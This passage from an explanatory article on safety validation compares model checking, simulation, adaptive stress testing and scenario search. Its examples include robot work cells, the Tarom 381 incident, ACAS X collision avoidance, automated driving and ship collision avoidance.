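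Huck and colleagues marked the collision state instead. The same algorithm then keeps every behaviour that can end in a collision and removes the rest.

A model checker would be less convenient here. This kind of program explores every state a model can reach to test whether a requirement always holds, but it typically returns just one sequence that breaks the requirement. An engineer then fixes the cause and runs the program again to find the next sequence. With a pessimistic model, much of that work would go into false alarms.

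For the cell with the override button, the resulting model has 90 states and 182 transitions. It contains loops because a worker can walk back and forth indefinitely, so Huck and colleagues limited sequences to ten events (the thesis gives the limit as 12). Within that limit, 22 sequences were unsafe. In one, the worker starts the robot in override mode, walks to the table, picks up a part, walks back and puts the part down in front of the running robot.

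### Replaying only the worker's actions

The next step is to find which of these sequences are dangerous once physics and timing are taken into account. Replaying every event in order would not show this. Suppose that in one sequence the worker starts the robot and approaches, the robot stops, and the worker then enters the shared space. If the simulator follows this order strictly, the robot will always have stopped before the worker arrives.

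Huck and colleagues therefore keep only the worker's actions and let the simulated robot respond to them. For example, suppose the edge of the scanner zone is one metre from the shared space and the robot takes 0.8 seconds to stop. A worker walking at 1 metre per second reaches the shared space after the robot has stopped, but one walking at 1.6 metres per second gets there in about 0.6 seconds, while the robot is still moving.

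Because the outcome depends on such details, the simulator runs each sequence several times with different motion settings. A budget of 500 runs allows 22 runs for each of the 22 sequences. Huck tried the extreme settings first, starting with the highest values, assuming that fast movements leave a safety system the least time to respond. This found slightly more unsafe sequences than choosing the settings at random.

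### Comparison with searching only in simulation

The team compared the two-layer method with two methods that search directly in the simulator. One picks events at random. The other, Monte Carlo tree search, builds sequences event by event and returns more often to choices that led to high risk scores. The team gave each method 500 simulation runs and repeated the test ten times with different random numbers. They ran the tests on the cell with the override button and on a more complex cell, in which a worker and a robot assemble a gearbox together with no safeguard between them.

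The two-layer method found significantly more unsafe sequences than either alternative in both cells. Much of its advantage in the simpler cell comes from how rare unsafe sequences are there. A random draw of 500 of the 17,441 sequences would include, on average, fewer than one of the 22 unsafe ones. Tree search did better than random choice in that cell.

The gearbox cell has only 366 possible sequences, and the simple model marked 83 of them as unsafe. Five hundred random draws would cover about three quarters of the sequences, and in this cell random choice found more unsafe ones than tree search. Huck suggests this is probably because unsafe sequences are easy to find in a cell with such weak protection, which favours a method that samples broadly.

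The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the two-layer method. The method requires engineers to model the robot and the safety requirement as well as the worker, and the budget of 500 runs does not include that effort. The same team planted the flaws and wrote the simple model, which includes the override mode. Engineers who did not suspect a flaw might leave it out of their model.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

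The researchers also checked where the simple model and the simulation disagreed. The last row of the table comes from Huck's thesis, which adds a light curtain to the gearbox cell. A light curtain is a barrier of light beams that stops the robot when someone reaches through it, but this one responds slowly.

| Cell | Both unsafe | Missed alarms | False alarms | Known dangers caught | Alarms confirmed |
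|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override button | 22 | 1 | 0 | 96% | 100% |
| Gearbox | 44 | 11 | 39 | 80% | 53% |
| Gearbox with light curtain | 13 | 0 | 70 | 100% | 16% |

The share of known dangers caught is the number of sequences that both layers found unsafe, divided by that number plus the missed alarms. For the gearbox cell, this is 44 / (44 + 11) = 80%. The thesis reports slightly different counts for the same cell (45 confirmed sequences and 38 false alarms), but the result hardly changes.

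These percentages cover only the dangers that at least one method found in simulation. Nobody knows the true total, because finding it would mean simulating every sequence with every motion setting. Any dangers that all the methods missed would lower the share caught. But some of the false alarms may be real dangers that appear only at settings the team did not try.

The simple model leaves out durations, so it cannot represent the light curtain stopping the robot in time. The model for this cell is therefore the same as before and marks the same 83 sequences. Because the curtain often does stop the robot in time, 70 of the 83 are false alarms. Even so, the two-layer method found more real dangers in this cell than the other methods did with the same number of runs.

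One danger the simple model missed in the gearbox cell is that a worker bent over the workpiece can accidentally press the start button with an elbow while reaching for a part. The robot then starts and can hit the worker's head.

In the simple model, reaching for a part and pressing the button are separate actions, so reaching can never start the robot. More pessimistic assumptions about timing, space or what counts as a collision would not change that, because none of them links the two actions. In the simulator, the arm and the button have shapes and positions, so they can touch without anyone having planned it. Tree search found the resulting collision.

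Huck and colleagues suggest using part of the simulation budget for a search that does not depend on the simple model. Huck also proposes starting a tree search from the sequences the simple model marks as unsafe, then letting it depart from them. Either approach could find a case like the elbow.

The robots in these cells are conventional automation with a few operating modes. Huck notes that a suitable simple model is hard to write when the system's behaviour depends on a neural network that nobody fully understands. The model could allow any output from the network at any moment, but it would then mark many harmless sequences as unsafe. Huck thinks searching directly in simulation may suit such systems better.

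### The Tarom 381 automation surprise

Aviation researchers combined a simple model with a detailed simulation to study a real incident, which also involved conventional automation. According to the *Report on the incident on 24 September 1994 during approach to Orly*, by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), an Airbus A310 of the Romanian airline Tarom was approaching Paris with 186 people on board. The captain was flying by hand, but the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was still on. The co-pilot had selected an altitude of 4,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing and climb.

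At about 1,700 feet, the captain asked for more flap. Moving the flap lever lowered the maximum permitted speed at once, from 210 to 195 knots. The aircraft briefly reached 197, which triggered the speed protection. The automation switched from the mode that holds a chosen vertical speed to one that aims for the selected altitude. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the new mode was a climb mode, and the autothrottle began to add power.

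The crew were trying to slow down and land, and they did not notice the change. A triple click sounded, but nobody commented on it. The separate overspeed alarm would have sounded only at four knots above the limit.

The captain pushed the nose down to counter the extra power and then, probably by accident, trimmed the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. When the captain later applied full power, the aircraft pitched up to 60 degrees, climbed to 4,100 feet and stalled. The crew regained control about 800 feet above the ground, and nobody was hurt. BEA concluded that the trim movement and the rapid increase in thrust were the direct causes, and that both followed a mode change the crew had not understood.

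Researchers call an event like this mode change an automation surprise, because the automation does something its operators do not expect. In *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011) searched for such surprises in a similar speed protection system on the Airbus A320. They modeled the pilots, the automation and the aircraft as state machines.

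The simulated pilots have a "mental mode" of climbing, descending or flying level. This is a crude model of what pilots believe, but pilots should at least be able to predict whether their aircraft will go up or down. The simulated pilots can select an altitude, begin a climb or descent, and move the flaps, but they extend the flaps only when they intend to descend. The model checker searched for a run in which the aircraft climbs more than 90 feet in one step while the pilots' mental mode is descent.

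An accurate model of the aircraft would need differential equations, and methods that search such models exhaustively can seldom handle more than five continuous variables. Bass and colleagues replaced the equations with rough relations. For example, if the nose is up, the altitude will increase. The model checker then looks for states s₀ to sₖ that satisfy a single formula, which Rushby (2016), in *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions*, writes as:

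I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬(P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ))

*I* means that the starting state is allowed, *T* that the system can move from one state to the next, and *P* that a state meets the safety requirement; ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Any solution is therefore a possible run that breaks the requirement at some point. The solver treats altitude and speed as real numbers, so it can cover infinitely many values without trying each one. It checks runs of one step first, then adds a step at a time, in this case up to 20, so it would miss a surprise that takes more than 20 steps to develop.

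The model checker found a violation in a fraction of a second, but the scenario was physically absurd. The airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 in one step, just above the model's limit of 400, and later fell to zero in mid-air. The team added constraints that limited each change in airspeed to 10 and tied the altitude more closely to the aircraft's pitch.

The next violation resembled the Tarom incident. In it, the pilots begin a descent and extend the flaps while the selected altitude is above the aircraft. The speed limit falls from 400 to 180 while the aircraft is flying at about 200, and the automation switches to a climb. But the aircraft rises 301 feet in a single step with its nose only a few hundredths of a degree up, so the scenario still needed checking in a better simulation.

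A constraint that is too tight could remove a real danger along with the absurd ones. The search cannot miss a surprise of the specified kind within its limit of 20 steps if the rough relations allow everything a real aircraft can do and the models of the pilots and the automation are right. But the team wrote the relations by hand instead of deriving them from the aircraft's equations, so they might rule out something a real aircraft can do.

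### Confirming the surprise in simulation

Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) paired the model checker with a simulation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, using the Tarom incident as a test case for both. According to Rushby, they reproduced the model checker's scenario in a simulator called Work Models that Compute. The simulator represented flight much better than the model checker's crude model did, but it could follow only one run at a time, while the model checker could examine many possible runs.

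*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2014), the journal version, reports that both methods found the Tarom surprise. The simulation also found other surprises associated with the same flight logic. As in the gearbox cell, the detailed model showed problems that the simple one had not.

The researchers already knew about the incident when they built their models, so finding it again is weak evidence that the method would have predicted it. The additional surprises are better evidence because nobody had set out to find them. Houser, Bolton and colleagues later developed ways for a model checker to generate different types of scenario for an agent-based simulation, which makes the combination a routine source of test cases.

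### Model checking inside Brahms

In *Aviation Safety*, NASA researchers Rungta, Brat and colleagues applied model checking to a detailed simulation without writing a separate simple model. They modified Brahms, the simulator that several of them had used to recreate the Überlingen collision. In the modified version, a scheduler works through the durations of activities systematically instead of letting them vary at random, and each combination produces one complete run.

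The scheduler does not record the states it has visited, because storing the beliefs and activities of every simulated person and device would take too much memory. This makes it possible to search a large model, but the computer may explore the same state more than once.

Each run took about 15 minutes, and Rungta and colleagues estimated that generating all the runs would probably take a few weeks. They therefore tried only the minimum, median and maximum duration of each activity. About a third of these runs ended in a collision, compared with two of the ten random runs. The search gave extreme durations the same weight as typical ones, so this fraction is not an estimate of the real risk.

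The systematic search also found the order of events from the night of the accident, which the ten random runs had missed. That night, the controller finished handing over the delayed flight to Friedrichshafen before TCAS issued its first traffic alert. In all ten random runs, the handover came after the resolution advisory. Some of the runs with the real order ended in a collision, but in others the controller noticed the conflict and resolved it.

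This search varied only the durations. Every rule for updating a belief applied with certainty, so the simulated people never misread a display or forgot a task by chance. Rungta and colleagues planned to add such errors later.

Testing only three durations for each activity can also miss a danger that lies between them. In the earlier encounter, TCAS tells a crew to descend at 1,500 feet per minute while the other aircraft is descending at 1,000. Suppose the crew's delay can range from 0 to 25 seconds. Any delay between 3 and 11 seconds leads to a near mid-air collision, but if analysts test only 0, 12.5 and 25 seconds, all three runs look safe because the aircraft pass 175, about 138 and 350 feet apart.

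## Searching for the most likely path to failure

Choosing the crew's delay at random would have exposed that danger quickly, because about a third of the delays between 0 and 25 seconds lead to a near mid-air collision. Random choice is much less effective on a mature system, where a failure usually requires several unlikely events in the right order.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, instead of random choice, to select disturbances such as a turn by another aircraft. A program tries disturbances, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns which ones bring higher rewards. The reward steers the program towards the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, which is conventional automation.

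### Rare failures and easy ones

In one large set of simulated encounters that Lee and colleagues cite, the probability of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X was about 0.000174 per encounter. At that rate, random simulation needs about 5,700 runs, on average, to produce one. Rarer failures require far more runs. Katz and colleagues give the example of a probability of one in a billion, which takes billions of runs to estimate reliably. Stroeve's desktop computer, which simulated 50,000 encounters in ten minutes, would need about 139 days to simulate one billion.

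Random simulation is slow because it doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. A run that comes within 150 feet of a collision has no more influence on later runs than one that misses by ten miles.

Importance sampling is a partial remedy. Analysts draw unusual disturbances more often than they really occur, then give those runs less weight when they estimate the failure rate. Deciding which disturbances to favour is difficult. The cross-entropy method adjusts that choice over several rounds, using the runs that came closest to failure. According to Lee and colleagues, these methods improve on plain random sampling but do not use the fact that a run unfolds step by step.

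A search for any failure at all succeeds too easily. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into an automated vehicle's lane too late for the vehicle to avoid a collision. A search rewarded only for finding collisions could return many such cases, and engineers would learn little from them about the vehicle's design. Adaptive stress testing therefore ranks failures by probability.

### The objective and the reward

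At each time step *t*, the simulator is in a state *sₜ* and a disturbance *xₜ* occurs. A model of the surroundings, which analysts build from data or expert judgement, gives the probability p(xₜ | sₜ) of that disturbance in that state. The search looks for the disturbances that maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

on condition that the run ends in a failure. Multiplying is correct only if the disturbance at each step depends on the current state and not on earlier disturbances in some other way.

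Suppose a system fails if three disturbances occur in a row, each with a probability of 0.2. The probability of this path is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The system also fails if everything goes as expected except for one violent disturbance, which has a probability of 0.001. The first path is eight times as likely, although it needs three things to go wrong.

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over a run, so the product has to become a sum. Lee and colleagues do this with a reward in three parts:

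| Point in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | A fixed bonus |
| The run ends without a failure | Minus the miss distance |
| Any earlier step | log p(x \| s) |

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. Adding logarithms therefore ranks paths in the same order as multiplying probabilities. In the example, the natural logarithm of 0.2 is −1.61, so the three disturbances total −4.83. The logarithm for the single disturbance is −6.91. The path with three disturbances is still more likely, and converting −4.83 back to a probability gives 0.008.

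The bonus has to be large enough to make any failure score higher than any near miss. Suppose nothing unusual happens on a third path, which has a probability of 1, and the system comes within 3 units of failure. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so this path scores −3. Without a bonus, it would score higher than both failures. With a bonus of 100, the failures score 95.2 and 93.1, and the near miss still scores −3.

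The miss distance matters only until the search finds a failure. After that, the search maximizes only the probability of the failure, regardless of how violent the collision is.

For continuous quantities, such as a vertical rate, *p* is a probability density. A density can be used to rank encounters, but it is not the probability that an encounter will happen. It depends on the units and on the number of steps in the run, so small differences in density between encounters of different lengths mean little.

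*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two reasons for wanting the most likely failure. It reveals a weakness that engineers can fix, and its probability is an upper limit on that of any other single path to failure. But the limit doesn't apply to the combined probability of several paths. If the violent disturbance had 100 variants, each with a probability of 0.001, their combined probability would be 0.1, more than 12 times that of the most likely path.

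### Searching over random seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program. The researchers could run it but could not read or set its internal state. This is a problem for Monte Carlo tree search, the step-by-step method Huck used on the robot cells, because it has to return to a promising point in an earlier run and try something different from there. That normally requires restoring the simulator to its state at that point.

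Lee and colleagues get round this by controlling the random numbers. A simulator's random events come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same events. At each step, the search supplies a seed, which the simulator uses to draw a disturbance. To return to an earlier point, the search restarts the simulator and replays the seeds that led there. The simulator only has to output the probability of the last disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.

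The search builds a tree in which each branch is a seed. A run starts at the root and passes through four stages:

1. At each point already in the tree, the search either tries a new seed or reuses an earlier one. It adds a new seed only while the number tried there is below k × N^α, where *N* is the number of visits to that point.
2. When it reuses a seed, it picks the one with the highest value of Q + c × √(log N / n). *Q* is the average total reward after that seed, and *n* is how often the search has tried it.
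3. On reaching a point outside the tree, it adds that point and finishes the run with random seeds.
4. It uses the total reward to update *Q* for every seed it chose along the way, and it keeps a separate record of the best complete run.

In the ACAS X tests, *k* was 0.5, α was 0.85 and *c* was 100. After 100 visits to a point, the search would have tried about 25 seeds there. The square-root term favours seeds that the search has seldom tried, adding about 107 for a seed tried four times and about 43 for one tried 25 times. Between these two, the search therefore picks the less-tried seed unless its average reward is at least 64 lower.

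The drawback of using seeds is that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. If one seed makes an aircraft turn slightly too late to cause a collision, the search cannot move the turn slightly earlier and can only try more seeds. However, the method works on almost any simulator whose random numbers the analyst can control, no matter how many sealed programs it contains.

### Stress tests of ACAS X prototypes

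For the two-aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations from a statistical model of US air traffic. According to Katz and colleagues, researchers had fitted such models to nine months of radar tracks. Both aircraft carried the same ACAS X prototype. Each search kept its starting situation fixed and ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 one-second steps.

When pilots were not responding to an advisory, the search controlled how they flew, including their turns, climbs and changes of speed. Once a pilot was responding, the advisory determined vertical movement, but the search could still vary speed and turns.

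The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In the other 82, one may have been impossible from the starting situation, or the search may have missed it. The team sorted the failures by hand and found that most had several causes.

In several of the encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's normal delay in responding to an advisory. In one, ACAS X advises the first aircraft to climb while it is above the other. The two cross before its pilot responds, so the aircraft begins its climb from below. ACAS X later reverses the advisory, but the pilot needs time to respond to that too. The near mid-air collision occurs 36 seconds into the encounter, although the pilot responds exactly as the designers assumed.

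Fast turns and steep descents made such crossings harder to resolve. In one encounter, the first aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the second descended quickly. ACAS X has to estimate an intruder's motion from its distance, bearing and altitude, and a tight turn leaves less time to do so.

Other failures involved more unusual manoeuvres. Some pilots manoeuvred against the advisory throughout the response delay and then complied. The simulation allows this because pilots follow their original flight plan during the delay, and the search controls that plan. ACAS X still resolved most of these encounters. In another group of failures, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other just before they passed, leaving too little time for any advisory to work.

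The three-aircraft tests placed the aircraft at equal intervals around a circle, all heading for the centre and due to meet after about 40 seconds. With 1,000 simulations per search, the team found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. This result can't be used to judge how much more dangerous three-aircraft encounters are than two-aircraft ones, because the starting situations came from a different model and the searches were half as long.

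The most important failure involved the messages that pairs of aircraft exchange to avoid choosing the same direction. Each message is an instruction not to climb or not to descend. When three aircraft meet and one receives both instructions, it normally stays level while the other two pass above and below it. In the failures, all three received conflicting messages. ACAS X then gave all three the same vertical rate, and they closed on each other without gaining any vertical separation.

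The search confirmed this coordination failure, which the ACAS X developers already knew about. Its density was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. In another three-aircraft failure, one aircraft was caught between a second below it and a third descending from above. That encounter's density was 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶, nearly six billion times lower. The two densities can reasonably be compared because the encounters came from the same model and lasted almost equally long. The coordination failure needed much less unusual flying, which makes it a better candidate for a design change.

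Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random sampling on a laptop, giving both the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time increased, and random sampling found none. Equal time is a fairer test than an equal number of runs because tree search also uses time to maintain its tree. The result applies to short searches from fixed starting situations. Random sampling finds near mid-air collisions when analysts can run millions of simulations, each from a new starting situation.

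### Failures in one system but not the other

Engineers replacing TCAS with ACAS X also need to know whether the new system fails in encounters that the old one handles. Searching for failures of ACAS X alone and then replaying each one with TCAS would spend much of the search time on encounters in which both systems fail. Differential adaptive stress testing instead searches two simulators at once, which are identical except that one contains the system under test and the other contains the baseline. Both receive the same seeds.

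The reward combines the results of the two runs:

| | Failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Bonus | Minus its miss distance |
| Baseline | Minus the bonus | Plus its miss distance |

The log-probabilities from both simulators are added at each step. The tree search needs no changes because it treats the pair as a single simulator.

As a side effect of the formula, the baseline's miss distance still counts in the differential version after the search finds a failure, whereas miss distance stops mattering at that point in the ordinary version. An extra unit of separation in the baseline run counts as much as making the disturbances about 2.7 times as probable, so the search can prefer an encounter that the baseline handles with plenty of room over a more probable one that it handles only narrowly.

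Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft starting situations in each direction, with 3,000 simulations per search, and kept the ten best paths from each:

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Near mid-air collisions | 28 | 39 |
| Starting situations that produced them | 10 | 22 |

The team found it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures, because ACAS X also did better in large random simulations. In those simulations, it reduced near mid-air collisions by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. The search results add only a little evidence that ACAS X is safer. Several paths from one starting situation can be variants of the same failure, so the last row is the better comparison. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would arise by chance about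 one time in 20. Neither count measures the rate of failure in real traffic.

In one failure, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they were moving too fast to do so before they crossed in altitude. ACAS X then issued stronger advisories in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. When the same encounter was simulated with TCAS, it issued no resolution advisory and the aircraft passed safely.

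In another, one aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS alerted both crews early enough to prevent the near mid-air collision, but ACAS X did not. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids many unnecessary advisories but leaves crews less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending steeply.

In one failure specific to TCAS, the timing of the advisories and the pilots' delay in responding combined to cause a near mid-air collision. Two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its advisories just as the aircraft crossed. By the time the pilots responded, their manoeuvres were bringing the aircraft back together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots could respond. The reversed manoeuvres then led to a third crossing, where the near mid-air collision occurred. ACAS X avoided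 this by issuing its advisories slightly earlier and keeping to them.

The team judged all the ACAS X failures to be rare in actual operations. But the steep climbing turn had a probability density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, the highest of any two-aircraft failure they describe and far above the triple crossing's 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Either such encounters are more common than the experts thought, or the traffic model overestimates how often they occur. The search cannot determine which, because it takes its probabilities from that model.

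### Assumptions about pilots, sensors and alerts

Every simulated pilot in these tests complies perfectly, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. The tests therefore leave out late, weak and missing responses, including the late descent in UCA-1. This is a serious omission, given how much pilot behaviour mattered in Stroeve's experiments.

The method does not require obedient pilots. An analyst could treat a pilot's response delay as another disturbance, with its own probability. In Stroeve's model, about one response in 5,500 takes longer than 18 seconds, so a delay that long would reduce the path's score by about 8.6. The search would then include such a delay only where it led to a failure with a smaller reduction in score than unusual flying did.

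Which failures look likely would depend on how analysts model the delay. Suppose that a crew that has not responded after five seconds has a 50% chance of waiting each further second. Waiting until 18 seconds then takes 13 such events in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 8,192. Now suppose instead that one crew in 100 mistakes a visible aircraft for the one that triggered the advisory, and that this mistake always causes an 18-second delay. The same delay now takes only one disturbance and is about 82 times as likely. A search using the first model might pass over the loss scenario for UCA-1 and select a failure that hardly ever happens.

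The tests used noise-free sensors, so they could not find failures caused by measurement errors like those Stroeve simulated. Lee and colleagues suggest adding random variation to the sensors, the pilots' responses and the aircraft's motion in future work.

The simulation also leaves out the effect of the earlier traffic alerts. A crew that already knows about the other aircraft is less likely to climb suddenly into its path, so the team considers these sudden manoeuvres even rarer than the model predicts. Leaving out this human response makes the system look worse, while assuming perfect compliance has the opposite effect.

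Koren and colleagues add that the search can settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall. The "most likely failure" is therefore only the most likely one found in 2,000 simulations per encounter.

### Pedestrians, drivers and realistic behaviour

Driving was an early extension of the method. In an example from Koren and colleagues, an automated car travelling at 11.2 metres per second is 35 metres, or about three seconds, from a crosswalk where a pedestrian is starting to cross. The search controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and a collision counts as a failure. A run that ends without a collision incurs a large penalty, which grows with the final distance between the car and the pedestrian.

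This version uses the Mahalanobis distance instead of the log-probability. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a disturbance is from the average, allowing for how much each quantity usually varies. It is easy to compute but can change the ranking of failure paths. For example, one movement three standard deviations from the average has a distance of 3, while three movements of 1.5 standard deviations each have a total distance of 4.5, so the search ranks the single extreme movement higher. But if the disturbances follow a normal distribution, their log-probability falls with the square of the distance. The squares add up to 9 and 6.75, so the three moderate movements are about three times as likely.

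*Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (Mondelli, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries another way to keep the simulated people realistic, using a driver model learned from recorded traffic. The search chooses only the point on the road that a simulated driver is trying to reach, instead of a long sequence of steering and braking decisions. The model works out how the driver gets there while reacting to the automated car.

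The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which estimates from earlier runs how dangerous each goal is likely to be and tries those that look either dangerous or uncertain. It scores a run by the smallest distance between the two vehicles. In each test, the automated car was trying to change to the right lane:

| Starting position of the other car | Collisions, random goals | Collisions, guided search |
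|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% |
| In front, to the right | 12% | 35% |
| Behind | 3% | 21% |

Each figure comes from 75 runs. The automated car's planner assumed that other drivers would stay in their lanes and keep a constant speed. When the other car started in front, the search found that its braking could cause a rear-end collision. When it started behind, the dangerous behaviour was overtaking and moving into the right lane first. Both are ordinary driving behaviours, and they show that the planner's process model made a false assumption about the human driver.

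This search relies on the learned model to keep drivers realistic, rather than maximising the probability of the behaviour as adaptive stress testing does. It can vary only where the drivers want to go, and Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover drivers who are drunk, distracted or panicking.

*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) returns to tree search but replaces the disturbance probabilities with penalties for unrealistic behaviour. Li, Deng and Sun simulated traffic in four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong. The search controlled one vehicle's steering, acceleration and braking, while the other vehicles followed a standard driving model. It received a reward for a collision and penalties for sharp turns, harsh acceleration and other signs of unnatural driving.

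Collisions occurred in 85% of searches with these penalties and 75.6% without them. There were no collisions when the chosen vehicle also followed the standard driving model. The penalties shifted the vehicle's behaviour towards hard braking, which Li and colleagues consider closer to how real collisions happen. They also made the later stages of the search more cautious. In those stages, they subtracted the square-root term in the selection formula instead of adding it, which favours actions that have done well consistently. This roughly halved the penalty for harsh acceleration.

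The 85% is weak evidence about any particular automated car. It shows that a vehicle controlled by the search can usually collide with normal traffic, a kind of failure that is too easy to find. The penalties make the collisions look more natural but do not show how probable those collisions are. An engineer would still need a model of real driving to decide which collisions deserve attention.

### Learned search policies and failure samplers

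Tree search starts from scratch for each new encounter. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network that can choose disturbances in many encounters. They test a conventional collision avoidance program on a simulated ship. The network steers two other ships by setting up to five waypoints for each, with limits that keep them moving towards their destinations. An earlier method adjusted the other ship's motion frequently, which could produce erratic pursuit.

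After training on 100 traffic situations, the network caused collisions in 68 of them. In some of the remaining 32, a collision was impossible because the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach the ship under test. The avoidance program had a known weakness, which was that it responded to only one ship at a time, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method can exploit a flaw than that it can discover one. The 68 collisions also occurred in the training situations, so they don't show how well the network would do in new traffic.

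The network has a memory meant to compensate for the parts of the simulator it cannot observe. Over five training runs, it averaged 66.8 collisions per 100 situations, compared with 65.2 for a similar network without memory. That difference is small relative to the variation between runs, since the network without memory ranged from 58 to 71. Each run took five or six days on average, so the approach is worthwhile only if engineers reuse the result.

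The trained network was hard to reuse when the system under test changed. The original program avoided collisions by turning right. When Sitorus and colleagues made it turn left instead, the number of collisions the network found fell from 68 to 19. After further training on both versions, the count rose to 55. A revised system may therefore have a low count because the search has not adapted to it, rather than because it is safer.

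The reward also differs from the one in the original method. It favours small changes of course, as a proxy for probable behaviour, but it also rewards the other ships for steering towards an interception. The resulting collisions look plausible but are not necessarily the most likely. Real crews would normally try to avoid the ship, but the other ships in the simulation have no collision avoidance.

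Researchers have also extended adaptive stress testing to software that is harder to inspect than a collision avoidance table. Li and colleagues cite work that combines the method with tree search to find small prompt changes that make planners based on large language models fail.

Other researchers generate a range of failures instead of searching for the single most likely path. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a sample in many small steps, to generate collisions at a road intersection. It aims to produce failures in roughly the same proportions as random simulation would. The study measures this by density, which is higher when the generated failures lie where simulated failures are common, and by coverage, the share of simulated failures that have a generated one nearby.

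The diffusion model scored 0.89 for density, compared with 0.64 for the cross-entropy method, which generated too many unlikely failures. Its coverage was 0.80. In one of the traffic situations, the cross-entropy method also missed two groups of failures that were prominent in the random simulations.

Generating each sample takes many steps, so *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trains a "student" model to imitate a 1,000-step model in fewer steps. The student came close to the original in both density and coverage in three of the four traffic situations. A faster sampler makes it practical for a car's planner to account for possible failures while choosing a path.

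## Searching for many different kinds of failure

A sampler that produces each kind of failure in the same proportion as random simulation mostly returns the common kinds. If 95% of simulated collisions are rear-end collisions, about 95 of every 100 sampled collisions will be too. A search for the single most likely failure returns even less variety.

Designers need a varied collection of failures because different failures need different fixes, and because only a range of cases shows where a system stops working. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) also argue, in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, that the single worst case is usually easy to find and unlikely to happen, such as a user who keeps pushing a robot arm's joystick in the wrong direction. A designer would learn more from knowing how imprecisely a user can steer before the arm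 goes to the wrong object.

Researchers have found different kinds of failure by ranking human mistakes, by keeping the worst failure in each cell of a grid, and by feeding unexpected human inputs to a system in stages.

### Mistakes in a fixed routine

There are 4,096 sequences of six actions for the factory worker who shares a space with a robot arm and a driverless cart. Huck and colleagues first use a small state machine to remove the impossible ones, which leaves 266.

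The next step is to rank these sequences by error distance, the smallest number of basic errors that turns the normal routine into a given sequence. The four basic errors are inserting an action, omitting one, substituting one for another, and swapping two neighbouring actions. Every sequence has six actions, so an insertion removes the last action, and an omission adds an arbitrary action at the end.

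| Sequence | Errors | Error distance |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, pick up, wait, walk, put down, wait | None (the normal routine) | 0 |
| Walk, pick up, wait, walk, wait, put down | One swap | 1 |
| Walk, wait, wait, pick up, wait, wait | Three substitutions | 3 |

Error distance is a rough substitute for probability. Huck and colleagues reason that most real mistakes consist of a few basic errors in a normal routine, so their search starts with the sequences closest to that routine. Unlike adaptive stress testing, their method needs no probability model. But it treats all basic errors as equally likely, so forgetting to wait for the cart counts the same as taking an unnecessary walk.

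The search has a fixed number of simulation runs and reserves up to 60% of them for exploration. In this stage, it simulates each sequence once, with the worker walking at normal speed and putting the part in the normal place, and records the risk score. The score rises as the worker gets closer to a fast-moving robot, and rises further with the force of any contact. A run counts as hazardous if the score exceeds 1.7, which means contact at more than 70% of the permitted force.

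The rest of the budget goes to making risky sequences worse. An optimiser starts with the highest-scoring sequence that is not yet hazardous and varies the walking speed and the position of the part to raise the score. It uses up to eight runs on a sequence before moving on to the next.

Huck and colleagues compared this search with choosing sequences and settings at random, and with a version that picks sequences with probability proportional to their risk scores. The table gives the average number of hazardous behaviours found in ten tests.

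| Budget | Random search | Highest risk first | Chance in proportion to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 runs | 26.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 |
| 300 runs | 17.2 | 16.9 | 11.9 |

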